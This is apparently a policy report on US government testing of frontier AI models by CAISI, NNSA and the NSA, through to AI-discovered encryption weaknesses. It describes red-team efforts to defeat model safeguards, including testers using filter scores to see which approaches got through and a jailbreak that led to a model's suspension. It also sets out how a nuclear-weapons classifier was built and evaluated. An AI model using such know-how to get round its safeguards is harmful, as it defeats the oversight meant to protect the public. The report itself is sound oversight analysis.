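The developer then provides the model, often in several versions. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes giving both institutes versions that ranged from completely unprotected to fully safeguarded, so testers could see how much the safeguards blocked. Anthropic also shared internal documents about how the safeguards worked and their known weaknesses. Testers could see the scores that its filters gave to each exchange, so they knew at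 once whether a change of approach was working. At the busiest times, Anthropic and the institutes were in contact every day.

CAISI can add tests from outside groups such as METR, RAND and SecureBio, which let it use their unpublished benchmarks. These are valuable because a model may have been trained on public questions and their answers. Evaluators from other agencies can take part in the testing, and they give feedback through TRAINS. CAISI reports the results to the developer, which decides what to fix. Anthropic fixed several weaknesses that the two institutes had found, one of which led it to redesign part of its safeguards. It credited the institutes jointly, so its account doesn't show how much CAISI contributed.

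The first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, date from August 2024, as MeriTalk notes. CAISI later renegotiated both to fit the Trump administration's priorities, and a spokesperson told Axios that the partnerships were continuing (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*). On 5 May 2026, CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

NIST's announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, reports that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on leading models that were still unreleased. That is about two a month since the first agreements, a respectable rate for a small office. But NIST didn't break down the figure, so three versions of one model might count as three evaluations, and a quick check might count the same as a month of attacks on a model.

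The new agreements also allow testing in classified environments, where cleared staff run a copy of the model on a secure network and can ask questions that contain secrets. A weapons designer can check whether the model's answer matches a real design without showing that design to the developer. But when the testers want the company to fix something, they can't tell it exactly what they saw. Anthropic and NNSA had already faced this problem.

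### The nuclear filter

NNSA began testing Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024, seven months before TRAINS existed. Its staff looked for ways someone could use the model to help develop nuclear weapons. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). NNSA later tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

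After a year of tests, NNSA and Anthropic set out to build a filter that could pick out worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from the many harmless ones about nuclear power, medicine and politics. Each held information it couldn't give the other, because NNSA's knowledge of nuclear weapons is among the most closely guarded in the American government and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* describes how they got round both restrictions.

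NNSA used what its staff had learned from the secret tests to write a list of signs that a conversation might be about building a weapon. It wrote the list at a classification level that let Anthropic's team use it. This way, NNSA could tell Anthropic what to look for without explaining how a weapon works or disclosing everything its testers had found. Anthropic then turned the list into a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories.

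To test the classifier without using real conversations, Anthropic generated artificial prompts, some harmful and some harmless, from examples that NNSA provided. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that there were more than 300. Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, whose experts checked whether the scores matched the correct labels. The two sides then repeated the process to improve the classifier.

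In this preliminary test, the filter detected 94.8% of the harmful prompts, wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones, and labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. The harmful prompts it missed were therefore its only mistakes. They made up 3.8% of all prompts and 5.2% of the harmful ones, so about 73% of the prompts must have been harmful (3.8 ÷ 5.2). In a set of 300, that would mean about 219 harmful prompts, of which the filter missed 11, and only 81 harmless ones.

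The filter raised no false alarms on 81 harmless conversations, but a filter that wrongly flagged 3.6% of such conversations would still have about a one in twenty chance of the same result. Dangerous conversations are also much rarer in real use than in the test set, because hardly any users are trying to build a bomb. If 10 out of 100,000 nuclear conversations were dangerous and the filter wrongly flagged 1% of the rest, it would catch nine or ten of the dangerous ones and raise about 1,000 false alarms.

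The filter raised false alarms when Anthropic began using it on some of Claude's real traffic. News from the Middle East had prompted many people to ask about nuclear weapons, and the filter flagged some of their conversations. A second tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly identified them as harmless. The filter also caught Anthropic's own testers, who were sending deliberately worrying prompts and didn't know it was running. These results are better evidence than those from artificial prompts, though Anthropic gave no figures for the filter's performance in real use.

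A more basic limit is that NNSA could list only the signs it could describe at the lower classification level. If the most telling sign of a weapons project is secret, the filter may not cover it, and Anthropic has no way of knowing what is missing. Outside researchers cannot check the list either. Anthropic offered to share its approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, but those developers would also have to trust NNSA's choices.

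Even so, the filter is a good example of secret knowledge turned into something a company can use. The work avoided most of the delays in the water company's case because NNSA did the testing itself and already understood what the results meant. It took more than a year, which is acceptable for a lasting safeguard against a well-understood danger but far too slow for a warning about an attack already being planned. TRAINS doesn't deserve much credit for the filter, since the work began before the taskforce did and ran directly between NNSA and the company.

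### A small office without a law behind it

Presidents and commerce secretaries set CAISI's duties, which no statute defines, and can change them without asking Congress. No law obliges companies or other agencies to act on CAISI's findings. According to Transformer, CAISI had only a marginal role in mid-2026 when the administration restricted two Anthropic models and delayed one of OpenAI's. CAISI seems to have tested one of the Anthropic models days before it went offline, but the results apparently had little influence on the decision.

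CAISI has to coordinate several of the largest departments in the US government, but it is also short of money and staff. Transformer puts its 2026 funding at about $15 million, including part of a loan from a government technology fund, and says that the UK's AISI has almost six times as much money and more than three times as many staff. ABC News puts CAISI's funding at $10 million, about one-eighth of AISI's budget. The loan probably accounts for most of the difference between the two estimates of CAISI's funding.

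Its leadership has also been unstable. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, as director, then dropped him within days. A department official said it had "decided to move in a different direction" while Burns was still completing the paperwork (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). The Washington Post reported that the White House had forced Burns out after realising he had worked for Anthropic (cited in MeriTalk, *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*). Anthropic was then in a dispute with the Pentagon.

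Rival companies might reasonably worry that a director who had to judge a former employer would favour it, or that Burns would know too much about how to spot their tricks. But the Post's account suggests an objection to Anthropic in particular. Many of the people best qualified to run CAISI have worked for one of the few companies it tests, and they now have reason to think that a quarrel between that company and the White House could end their appointment in its first week.

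Chris Fall, a former Energy Department science official, took over. In May, days after the new testing agreements, the Commerce Department removed its announcement of them. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reports that the old address showed an error page and later redirected to CAISI's site. The department gave no explanation. NIST has its own copy of the announcement, so the public lost little information, and the agreements seem to have continued. Still, a company that had just promised to hand over unreleased models might reasonably have wondered whether the department still wanted them.

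In July the Commerce Department confirmed that Fall was resigning after three months, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. The department expected to name a permanent successor within weeks, according to The National CIO Review's *Federal AI Standards Director Resigns Three Months After Appointment*, but had not done so by November. By then CAISI had also stopped publishing its reports. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, has been running CAISI alongside his main job.

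In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. The move could help solve the problem Transformer described, since officials who work near the president are harder to leave out of decisions. It could also make it harder for them to report something the president doesn't want to hear. Developers had agreed to share their models with a technical office in Commerce, not with the president's staff.

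### What voluntary testing has won

CAISI's defenders can point to the access companies have given it. Five leading developers have agreed to let government staff test their models before release, and at least some have provided versions without safeguards and internal accounts of known weaknesses. No American regulator had comparable access. Congress might have taken years to require such access by law, and a company that complied only because it had to would have little reason to offer daily calls or volunteer a list of its flaws.

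The companies also benefit from expert testing, some of it by people with secret knowledge that no ordinary contractor could offer. In Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*, Natasha Crampton, who runs Microsoft's responsible AI work, called rigorous testing essential to building trust in AI. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. The access is useful even if companies support this testing because they prefer a friendly tester to a regulator that can stop a launch.

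Like CAISI, Britain's AISI can't compel developers to give it access. Yet Transformer found that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models listed several weaknesses found by AISI and none found by CAISI. CAISI reports to developers in confidence, so it may have found some that they didn't mention. Still, CAISI's size and its weak position within the government are more likely explanations for the difference than voluntary access, which should have hindered AISI as well.

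Congress could improve both while keeping the testing voluntary. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which a House committee considered in June 2026, would write CAISI's present duties into law and raise its funding to $20 million. It would also order a study of whether the centre should leave NIST. Sponsors of a broader draft bill wanted to authorise $100 million. A statute would make it harder for a future commerce secretary to drop the testing altogether. It probably wouldn't have kept Burns in the post unless it also limited the administration's power to choose and dismiss the director.

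## The NSA's role in frontier model testing since June 2026

In June 2026, the same month the White House stopped CAISI from publishing its test reports, President Trump gave the NSA a leading role in testing the hacking capabilities of frontier models. Under Executive Order 14409, the agency's director decides which models are capable enough for the government to ask to see them before release. The NSA had worked on AI security for almost three years by then, but its public work had mostly been advising organisations on protecting the AI systems they use, which is a different job from judging a company's unreleased model.

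### The AI Security Center

General Paul Nakasone, then the NSA's director, announced the AI Security Center in September 2023. He placed it in the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, where NSA staff work with private companies, mostly using unclassified material. The new centre was to use the NSA's foreign intelligence to work out how other states might steal or tamper with American AI, and to develop guidance and evaluation methods from it.

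The centre's published work is practical and fairly modest. In April 2024 it advised organisations that run AI models built by others to protect the model files, limit access to them and monitor the models' behaviour. In May 2025 it added advice on training data, such as how to verify where data came from and detect tampering. CISA, the FBI and allied cyber agencies, including Britain's NCSC, signed both documents.

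All of this concerns attacks on AI systems. Measuring how much AI helps an attacker requires different tests, and Biden's 2024 memorandum had already asked the centre to build classified ones. Three days after the executive order, Trump gave the centre another task in National Security Presidential Memorandum-11. The centre is to help industry secure data centres and advanced AI, possibly through joint testing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The executive order names the NSA's director but not the centre, so it's unclear how much of the model testing the centre does.

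### From Mythos to the executive order

Anthropic disclosed Claude Mythos on 7 April 2026 but declined to release it, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases and Temporarily Suspends Claude Fable 5* (2026). The model could find thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software. Anyone who finds such a flaw before the software's maker does may have a way into every computer that runs the program. If a model finds flaws faster than engineers can fix them, attackers gain more than defenders, at least at first. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026) reports that Anthropic therefore gave a preview to 150 organisations and experts in cyber defence, hoping they would repair the worst flaws before criminals and foreign states found them.

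Axios noted that cybersecurity had not been a high priority for the administration, which had cut CISA's funding and staff. After Mythos, officials first considered requiring the Pentagon to test only the models that federal, state and local governments use, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). By mid-May they were planning voluntary tests of advanced models in general, and the NSA was likely to handle the classified tests. Spy agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed over who should test models, and the White House seemed to prefer the spy agencies, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role*.

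The NSA itself was using versions of Mythos experimentally, according to New York Times reporting cited in Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*. Staff tested the defences of American military networks and measured how well the model could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks. The Times published this in August, but the agency must have had access by June, because parts of it temporarily lost access to Mythos 5 that month.

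Access to Mythos elsewhere in the government is harder to establish. CAISI tested Fable 5, the public model that Anthropic released on 9 June. Fable 5 shares an underlying model with Mythos 5 but has more safeguards, so testing it isn't the same as having Mythos. It is less clear whether CISA had Mythos in those months. Trump's order suggests that civilian defenders were short of such tools, since it gave CISA 30 days to help other agencies, states, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get them where appropriate.

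Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said in May that it would be "insane" for intelligence agencies not to have early access to models that could help with hacking and defence. He also wanted the Commerce Department to have a role. The argument in Washington was more about who else should see the models, and who would be in charge, than about whether the NSA should see them.

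### Section 3 of the order

Trump was due to sign the order in May but rejected it hours before the ceremony, saying he didn't want to endanger America's lead over China. He signed a revised version on 2 June. The third section of the White House's published text calls for a classified benchmark and a voluntary framework for sharing models. The responsible agencies had 60 days, until 1 August, to produce both. A separate provision gave the Treasury 30 days to set up a clearinghouse for software flaws.

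| Task | In charge | Consulted |
|---|---|---|
| Build the classified benchmark | Treasury, NSA, CISA | National cyber director, president's science adviser, Commerce (through NIST) |
| Decide what counts as a covered frontier model | NSA director | National cyber director, science adviser, CISA director, other Defense Department officials |
| Design the voluntary framework | Treasury, NSA, CISA | Same officials as for the benchmark |
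| Run the vulnerability clearinghouse | Treasury | National cyber director, NSA, CISA |

The benchmark is a set of scored tasks that measure hacking ability. A model that reaches a certain threshold becomes a covered frontier model. The agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a developer has no right to learn its model's score. NIST, CAISI's parent body, has input into how the benchmark works, but the NSA director doesn't have to consult it when deciding whether a model is covered.

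The wording leaves some doubt about what that decision covers. Read strictly, the sentence about the NSA director could refer only to setting the threshold, but Defense One and others take it to also include rulings on individual models. A later provision, which has developers ask "the Federal Government" whether a model qualifies, fits either reading.

Once a model qualifies, its developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". Press accounts often describe this imprecisely as 30 days before public release. A developer that plans to release a model to selected banks on 1 September and to everyone on 15 September could give the government access on 2 August, 44 days before the public launch. It could also offer two days and still comply, because 30 days is a maximum. The May draft set a minimum of 90 days before public release.

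David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, called the cut to 30 days a "game changer" because companies could take part without delaying a launch. Thirty days should be enough to run tests that already exist. AISI took four days to test GPT-6.2 Astra on its ranges in November, though it had spent five months building the hardest of them. But 30 days is a short time to find a serious problem, explain it to a company whose engineers lack clearances, and check the fix.

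The government and the developer choose the trusted partners together, but the order sets no criteria for choosing them. Partners get the model early so that they can find and fix weaknesses in their own systems, and the order specifically mentions critical infrastructure. A security firm or bank could gain a large commercial advantage from having the best model a few weeks before its competitors.

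The last clause of Section 3 prevents agencies from using the section as authority to require companies to get a licence or clearance before they develop or release a model. Officials have since described the clause as a ban on licensing, but agencies keep the powers they hold under other laws, as another clause of the order confirms. Companies can't go to court to enforce any part of the order.

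### The Treasury's clearinghouse

The clearinghouse handles flaws in ordinary software, while the framework covers the AI models that find them. If five companies use their models to search the same popular program, its maintainers may receive the same discovery five times, along with many false alarms. The clearinghouse is supposed to coordinate the searches, confirm which flaws are real, decide which need fixing first and help distribute the patches. Participation is voluntary for AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure.

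CISA would have been the obvious agency to run the clearinghouse, since it routinely warns companies about software flaws. The choice of the Treasury seems to partly reflect the influence of its secretary, Scott Bessent, over AI policy. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, thought the Treasury had become too involved, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). Funding was also uncertain. The Congressional Research Service noted that the order relied on existing funds and that the Treasury had not specifically requested any for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget.

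As a consultant to the clearinghouse, the NSA could learn of a flaw before the manufacturer has fixed it. The order does not specify whether the agency may use what it learns in the meantime. GCHQ's link with AISI raises the same question.

### CAISI's reports stop

A week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that White House officials, including Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government implemented the order (relayed in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*). CAISI could still test models and share results inside government. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

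CAISI's reports had directly helped American security. On 1 May it had published an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, and an earlier report had described security weaknesses in DeepSeek's models. In a letter to Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Senator Budd (2026), a Republican, argued that such reports help American businesses avoid unsafe products and outside researchers improve their own tests. He praised the NSA's expertise, supported its role, and asked for CAISI to work alongside it and publish "to the extent possible".

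The halt had no end date and appears to have lasted. The White House said the framework was complete by 1 August, which should have removed much of the reason for a pause, but ABC News found in November that CAISI was still not publishing its research. Officials could argue that they hadn't finished carrying out the order. In mid-August they were still settling what NIST and CISA would do in the reviews, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

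### The unpublished framework

The scheme's benchmark and its threshold are classified. The framework, which covers how companies hand over models and how the government protects them, is unclassified. The White House decided not to release it publicly, although outside observers had expected to read it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports an official's explanation that an unclassified document doesn't have to go to everyone. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August officials went through the finished version with a larger group of companies, and those not invited had to rely on leaks.

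People briefed at those meetings told Axios that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks. They said it does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". Companies should submit versions close to the ones they plan to release. During the review, the models would stay in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them. The NSA's director decides which models qualify, but officials from several agencies would take part in the review.

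One leaked provision would limit employees' access to a model during the review. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, takes this to mean the developer's own staff, but the leaked wording is too brief to show whether it does or only restricts who may use the government's copy. If Nolan is right, this could be one of the framework's most important provisions, because companies use new models internally for weeks or months before release, and a dangerous model can do harm during that time. It would also be expensive for a company whose engineers rely on the model.

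The framework leaves out open-weight models. Mitchell reported that officials told companies they might extend it to these models. Chinese developers such as Moonshot and Alibaba, which release some of the best open models, would have little reason to submit them. One source in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) said the scheme depends on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", which China doesn't care about.

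The reviews are still useful despite this gap, but only to buy time. AISI estimates that open models are four to six months behind the best closed ones, which suggests that an ability the NSA finds in an American model in January will be freely available by the summer. The benefit depends on what the trusted partners and the clearinghouse repair before then.

Outsiders can't judge how well that works while the partners' names are secret. Even allied governments may not know whether they qualify. The British government didn't answer repeated questions about it, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups called in September for the framework to be published. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White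 House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

### A tester that is also a customer

In late August, Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, told a conference in Maryland, "We want access to all the models." Defense One noted that access could mean using a model through the company's own service, running a copy on a government network, or receiving an unreleased version for testing. Kosiba didn't say which companies were cooperating or whether any had submitted an unreleased model.

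His remark mixes two jobs that Biden had tried to separate, testing models and using them. Under Trump's June memorandum, intelligence and defence agencies are supposed to form "deep, proactive partnerships" with industry and get the most advanced models to their staff without delay. The NSA therefore decides which models are dangerous enough to review and also wants to use the most capable ones, which could affect how it tests them. Staff might be slow to recommend safeguards that would make a model less useful to them, or might press for early access because they want to use the model rather than because they doubt its safety.

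Combining the jobs has a practical benefit, because people who use a model every day to look for weaknesses in foreign networks learn more about its real abilities than people who test it for a week. Kosiba also said that staff would check that the agency's use of AI complied with the law, but that reassurance concerns surveillance and does not separate the NSA's testing from its other interests.

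### A task force under the intelligence chief

On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of a new AI task force he called the Super Intelligence Force. Its other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). None of the four comes from the Commerce Department or CISA.

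The charter that the task force adopted on 15 October gave it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to decide how the government should deal with the technology. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) describes its first decisions. The task force asked the president's science advisers for a report on cyber, biological and control risks. Clayton and Cairncross took charge of following up a voluntary accord that AI chief executives had signed in September. Michael would build a system for AI companies to warn the government early of hacks, breaches and jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards).

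Michael's system matters most for the flow of warnings. Developers already report failures to CAISI in confidence, and they would now report some of the same failures to a body that the intelligence chief chairs, through a system that a Pentagon official designs. The leaders said they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". They did not discuss new laws or rules at the first meeting. *The national intelligence chief steering AI* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force was concentrating on existing law. Ferguson's commission can already investigate companies for unfair or deceptive practices, so the leaders can still put pressure on companies even though the reporting system is voluntary.

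### Why the NSA might be the right choice

One argument for having the NSA test frontier models is that its staff already hold clearances that recruits elsewhere wait months for, and it has secure computers on which to run a model against secret targets. Tens of thousands of people work at its Fort Meade headquarters, while CAISI has an annual budget of $10 million to $15 million. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, calls the NSA the only federal agency with the skills and staff to attack-test the best models.

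CAISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before its public launch in July, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, afterwards called the government's technical capabilities "impressive", according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). But CAISI is a small civilian office that would struggle to test every major model several times a year, and it couldn't match the NSA's knowledge of attackers.

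That knowledge could make the tests much better. In the water company example, NSA staff who knew about the foreign group could build a test around the controller and see whether a new model supplies the skill the group lacks. Such a test has to be secret, because anyone who read it could work out whom the NSA was watching.

Because the tasks are secret, models also cannot be trained on them, and a developer who wants to avoid designation cannot train a model to fail them.

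### A threshold nobody can contest

These are good reasons to hide the tasks but weaker reasons to hide the threshold. An exam board keeps its questions secret but publishes the syllabus and the pass mark, and the agencies could similarly state in general terms what a model must be able to do to qualify. Developers could tune a model to finish just below a published threshold. But at present even a cooperative company can't plan for a designation, and Congress can't judge whether the threshold is sensible.

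Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute think tank, summarized the developer's complaint in a post that Breaking Defense quoted: "You can decline the program. You can’t decline the label." If the NSA set up a model badly or scored it wrongly, the developer might never find out. The misconfigured router in AISI's Zero Energy range shows how easily such mistakes happen. AISI disclosed the mistake, so readers could discount the results. A similar mistake in a classified benchmark could be known only to the people who made it. It could also make a dangerous model look harmless, giving outside researchers no reason to re-examine it.

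Mingyan Liu makes the related criticism in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, with no qualified outsider to catch errors. Liu proposes that federally funded research centres such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory assess the evaluations. These centres have cleared staff and secure buildings, and they take no money from AI developers. Cleared agencies would still make the final decision. Liu also wants NIST to publish the criteria for trusted partners.

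Liu's plan would fix some of the problem without revealing any secrets, and its second half could start immediately, since the qualities that make a bank or power company a suitable partner aren't sensitive. But the assessors would be less independent than they look. They don't depend on AI companies, but the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, pays for much of their work. So they would be better at finding technical mistakes than at telling the NSA that its threshold was wrong.

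Others object to the whole arrangement from opposite political directions. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, told Nolan that AI oversight belongs in a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned", and she is a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, which would put it in one. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, expects a "de facto licensing regime" more arbitrary than anything Biden attempted. The Cato Institute (2026), which also favours light regulation, complains that outsiders don't know the criteria or which companies are involved. Smaller developers fear that customers will start to prefer models the government has reviewed, and that companies outside the process will lose sales even though they haven't failed any test.

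### Can a developer refuse?

Two episodes from June show what stands behind the voluntary scheme, although both happened before the framework was ready.

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, after the US government, AISI and others had spent weeks trying to defeat its safeguards. Three days later, the company received an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from accessing Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To comply, it switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the government's letter gave no details of the danger, and that officials had described only one narrow jailbreak, which exposed minor flaws that other public models could also find.

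The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that, by its account, blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic also promised to let federal authorities review future frontier models before release. The promise was formally voluntary, but Anthropic made it after being unable to sell its best models for more than two weeks, and its cooperation before the launch had not prevented the controls.

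On 25 June, news emerged that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners. This was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI began with 20 partners and that Altman told employees officials were approving customers one at a time. The company said this wasn't how it preferred to release models. It kept technical experts in Washington to answer CAISI's questions and launched the model publicly on 9 July.

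A White House official denied that anyone had given OpenAI permission. "No such permission is required or granted," the official told Axios, adding that companies alone decide when to release their models. The order does not require permission, but OpenAI had just seen Anthropic lose two models to an export control order, and releasing without the government's agreement would have been risky. Altman described the exchange as collaborative and said OpenAI had made "many changes" as a result, so the company may have thought some of the delay worthwhile.

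Evidence from after August is thinner. On 6 December VandeHei wrote that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows and sometimes slows them down, and that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models". He compared this to "a secret regulatory regime", though he approved of the government's approach. He also reported that officials had asked AI companies to pause some work that might help break encryption.

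VandeHei named none of the models and gave no dates. By "several" he may have meant little more than Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6, whose troubles were already public. If he meant others, officials have stopped models that the public doesn't know about, under a scheme whose legal basis excludes compulsory clearance. He attributes the rejections to the administration as a whole, so they don't prove that the NSA's director has a veto. Still, the word "rejected" is hard to reconcile with the White House's claim that release decisions rest entirely with the companies.

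The scheme would be convincingly voluntary if a company had declined a review, launched a highly capable model and suffered no consequences. Neither June episode comes close to that. Developers can refuse to hand over a model, but they can't refuse the designation, and they know the government has other powers it can use within days of a launch. Anthropic itself supports letting the government block unsafe releases, under a law with clear and public procedures. Such a law would take away developers' formal right to refuse, but it would also give them a published standard and a way to challenge decisions, which the present scheme lacks.

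## The encryption weaknesses that AI companies reported to the NSA in 2026

In 2026 researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet, and told the US government in private. The findings came from code-breaking work that officials later reportedly asked companies to pause. On 2 December the NSA and two other agencies warned the public, without naming the algorithms at risk.

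### What encryption protects

Encryption scrambles information so that only someone with the right key can read it. It protects bank logins, private messages and Wi-Fi networks, and helps secure cars and power grids, according to Paoletto in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*.

Public-key cryptography lets two computers that have never been in contact agree on a key while others may be listening, and prove who they are. It relies on calculations that are easy to do and very hard to reverse. In RSA, one of the two main systems, an attacker has to recover two large prime numbers from their product. In elliptic-curve cryptography, the other, a computer starts at a point on a curve and repeats a fixed step a secret number of times. An attacker who sees only the start and end points has to work out that number. Nobody has proved that either problem is hard, but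 cryptographers trust them because decades of attempts to find a fast solution have failed.

A large enough quantum computer could solve both problems. None exists yet, but NIST has published replacement standards, known as post-quantum cryptography, that use different mathematics. The main ones are ML-KEM, for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA, for the digital signatures that prove identity. Both rely on hard problems involving lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. The new algorithms run on ordinary computers, so organisations can adopt them now. But a large organisation has to find and replace the old algorithms in all its servers, devices and certificates, which can take years.

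Delay is especially harmful for secrets. An attacker who learns to forge signatures in 2030 can't use that skill against a system that changed its signatures in 2029, but an attacker who records an encrypted conversation in 2026 can read it in 2030. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes an NSA press release in which the agency says it believes adversaries are already collecting data for this purpose.

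### Private reports and a disputed pause

The private conversations began in the summer, according to VandeHei. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies hadn't broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

The companies may have described only their general progress in these first reports over the summer, and reported the specific weaknesses in the autumn. They later said they had found the weaknesses "in recent months" and reported them promptly, but they won't publish exact dates.

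Officials feared that China could steal the work, and VandeHei writes that the administration asked the companies to pause it. According to a Reuters report summarised by Faisal (2026) in *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking*, Anthropic had been on hold since October and Google's cryptography research nearly stopped in November. News of OpenAI's pause came out on 30 November. On 8 December, Barrett (2026) reported in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* that the NSA had pushed back on reports that it requested a pause. There is good evidence that the work slowed, but the government's role is disputed.

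### Four days in December

The NSA announced on 2 December that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some systems in use. The announcement came sooner than even the companies had expected. The agency said that the discoveries, together with quantum computing, posed "a significant threat". It told the owners, operators and suppliers of national security systems, which carry classified and military information, to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that these operators already faced a deadline of 1 January under the NSA's own rules.

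On the same day, the NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office issued a calmer joint statement for the general public, saying they did not see "an immediate and widespread threat". *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (The Rupture Brief, 2026) reports that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two texts. They are compatible if the attack is real but so expensive that few organisations could carry it out. *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026) suggested this reading within hours, but the agencies themselves had not explained the difference. That night, eight large technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the call for a faster move.

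Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's NCSC told journalists on 3 December that the centre had already learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, but he didn't say when. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that he called the discovery "new" and "valid". He wouldn't name the algorithms, but said he didn't expect criminals to be able to use the discovery. *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (The News International, 2026) reports that the Prime Minister's office also agreed with the NSA's assessment.

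On 5 December the two companies confirmed that the findings were theirs, in a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026). They said that the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and had always existed, that the public faced no immediate threat, and that NIST's post-quantum standards were unaffected. They had consulted the government closely on "what to disclose and when" and had restricted access to the findings. They planned to move their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, several years ahead of their previous schedule.

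### The lattice results

Research that Anthropic published on 30 November, two days before the NSA's warning, caused much of the confusion. It covered lattices, the mathematics behind the new standards, and included a theoretical attack that would need a quantum computer. Many readers assumed the NSA was warning about this work.

The lattice attack concerns the replacement standards, while the findings the companies reported privately concern algorithms in use now. Whitehouse said the two were "not in the same ballpark", and the companies confirmed on 5 December that they were unrelated.

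The lattice papers were public, so any cryptographer could study them. Soghoian (2026) reports in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that by 4 December outside experts had judged the work interesting but no threat to encryption in use. NIST (2026) had assessed the results by the evening of 3 December and remained confident in its standards.

Anthropic had published such work before. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and another on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher for bulk data. Neither attack affected systems in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green explained in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) how outsiders could check the results. The HAWK attack takes a few hours against a weakened version of the scheme, so anyone can run the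 code and see whether it recovers the keys. The AES attack speeds up a calculation that would still take far too long to finish, so experts have to check the argument.

### Could the NSA judge what others could not?

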